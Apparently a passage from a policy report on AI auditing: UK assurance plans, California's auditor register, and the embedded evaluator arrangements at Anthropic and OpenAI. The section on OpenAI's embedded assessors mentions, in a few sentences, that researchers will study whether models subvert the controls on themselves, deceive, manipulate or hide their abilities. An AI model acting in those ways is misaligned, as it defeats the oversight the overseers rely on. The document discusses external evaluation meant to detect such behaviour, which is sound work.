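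- Skills: assurance firms struggled to find people who knew enough about machine learning, law and governance.
- Information: clients were reluctant to share data and models, and didn't always know what an auditor needed.
- Innovation: assurance firms had few chances to develop new tests together with AI developers.

The UK government considered three remedies for the quality problem. It could support qualifications or a register for individual professionals, certify particular methods such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. It favoured the first and judged the market not mature enough for the other two.

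The roadmap's reasons were mostly practical. Experts still disagree about the best way to test many AI systems, so a certificate for one method could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification is also slow. Under one international cybersecurity scheme, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. Accrediting firms requires standards to assess them against, and few existed. On professional registration, the roadmap described setting up a regulated body immediately as potentially premature, and proposed a consortium that would first develop a skills framework. Britain had taken a similar approach to cybersecurity, where a national council sets standards of professional competence.

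This plan fits the evidence that training helps, but it improves competence much more than independence. A well-qualified auditor may still depend on a client for next year's fee. Of the three remedies, accreditation addresses this most directly, because an accreditor has to confirm that a firm works impartially. The list of four problems also omits the client's power to choose and pay the auditor. This is a serious gap in a document about trusted third parties, though a government hoping to build a market has an obvious reason not to start by taking away customers' choice.

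Since then, progress has been more visible in accreditation than in the profession. UKAS, the national accreditation service, linked its work on ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers to the roadmap and has since accredited BSI. But the sector still had no professional body in September 2026. The government had also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. The Labour government that made these plans left office in 2026, so its successor will decide how much of the roadmap to keep.

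### California's register and Virginia's study

California has gone further by passing laws about the auditors themselves. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two such laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

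A register of auditors would fill a gap seen in New York, where researchers had to search employers' websites to find out who was doing bias audits. California will have a list of auditors and standards to hold them to. However, a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list. Registration also doesn't prove skill unless someone tests the applicants or inspects their work.

The register's scope depends on what counts as a "covered AI audit", AB 1405's term for the work it regulates. If voluntary audits don't count, a company that sells hiring tools could still hire anyone to do one, and a customer might not realise that the auditor wasn't on the register.

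Virginia has taken the more cautious step of studying licensing. The mixed evidence on licensing accountants, dentists and teachers is a good reason to study the question first. A licence could keep out frauds, but it could also make audits scarcer and more expensive while there are still few competent auditors.

The software industry objects that separate state schemes will fragment the rules. The concern is reasonable, since a vendor might need a second audit in another state if its first auditor isn't registered there. But it is a better argument for common rules than for no rules. States with similar standards could, for example, accept each other's registered auditors. Illinois, which will require audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, would be a natural place to start, since the same few companies sell their models in both states.

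### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Any rule about auditors is hard to apply to frontier AI developers. Few outsiders understand the most capable models well enough to assess them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. Most of the evidence is confidential, and no law yet requires the developers to give outsiders access.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside assessors but does not define who qualifies. According to Desai, it also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings and the company's response. It leaves open how to handle conflicts of interest, so each company has written its own terms.

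Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, including how evaluations can go wrong. Evaluators also shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

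A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

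| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope. Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, and has to ask for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
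| Telling readers about the limits | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected important findings | Apollo Research can explain the conditions of its work, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused |

As written, Anthropic's terms give better access. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a particularly large gap, because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read it, but the public won't.

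The difference in redaction may be smaller than it looks. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it redacted heavily. A company can make a report much less persuasive this way even without a veto, so METR's right to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing is very important.

Transluce's terms address some of the usual threats to independence but not others. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the assessors' work, and Transluce has editorial control of its report. However, OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee, which offers some protection, though the committee belongs to the same organisation.

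OpenAI's programme also shows how little the accord requires. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought the pilot might well satisfy the accord, but not Altman's pledge. If a six-week review of selected tests satisfies the accord, almost any developer could comply.

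### A standard for independence, and its gaps

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Such a standard could supply the definition the accord lacks. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses people who recently left the company being evaluated, its past consultants and people with a job offer from it. Assessors must disclose if a competitor owns part of their organisation, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Donors to an evaluation organisation may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

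Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The standard could require two years between working for a company and assessing it, and a declaration of any job talks. OpenAI's terms already include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman's other complaint is harder to address, because an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if unpaid. Disclosure can't remove that incentive while companies decide who gets access, but a legal right to return would remove much of it.

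But he goes too far when he calls the evaluations themselves clearly captured. The loopholes would let a compromised assessor meet the standard, but they don't show that the present assessors are compromised. METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, yet it has publicly criticised the company's risk reports. That doesn't prove METR is never too gentle, but an organisation that wrote whatever would preserve its access probably wouldn't have published such criticism.

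An employer would also learn very little about a hiring tool from these assessments. They cover whether a model deceives people, escapes control or gives dangerous help, not whether a product built on it rejects older applicants or keeps their data too long. The two subjects require different expertise, and someone who can detect a model hiding its abilities may never have calculated an impact ratio.

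### CDT's conditions for a useful assessment

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. An assessment therefore has to cover the right risks and include the people who bear them, and it shouldn't mainly benefit the company that displays the result.

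An assessment also has to measure what it is supposed to measure, which CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls notoriously difficult. This is partly because assessors can't foresee every use of a system. A language model that answers questions about job advertisements without obvious bias may still rank résumés unfairly once an employer connects it to an applicant database.

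Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's AI governance work and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT notes that assessments against a defined standard are especially good at prompting action because a poor result can trigger a duty to fix the problem or keep a product off the market.

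For a hiring tool, this could mean that the auditor sends a report with a low impact ratio to both the regulator and the vendor. The vendor would then have 90 days to fix the tool or justify the gap, and the auditor would test it again. If the vendor did neither, the regulator could stop sales. The auditor's independence would matter even more under such a rule, because the vendor would gain much more from a lenient report than it does today.
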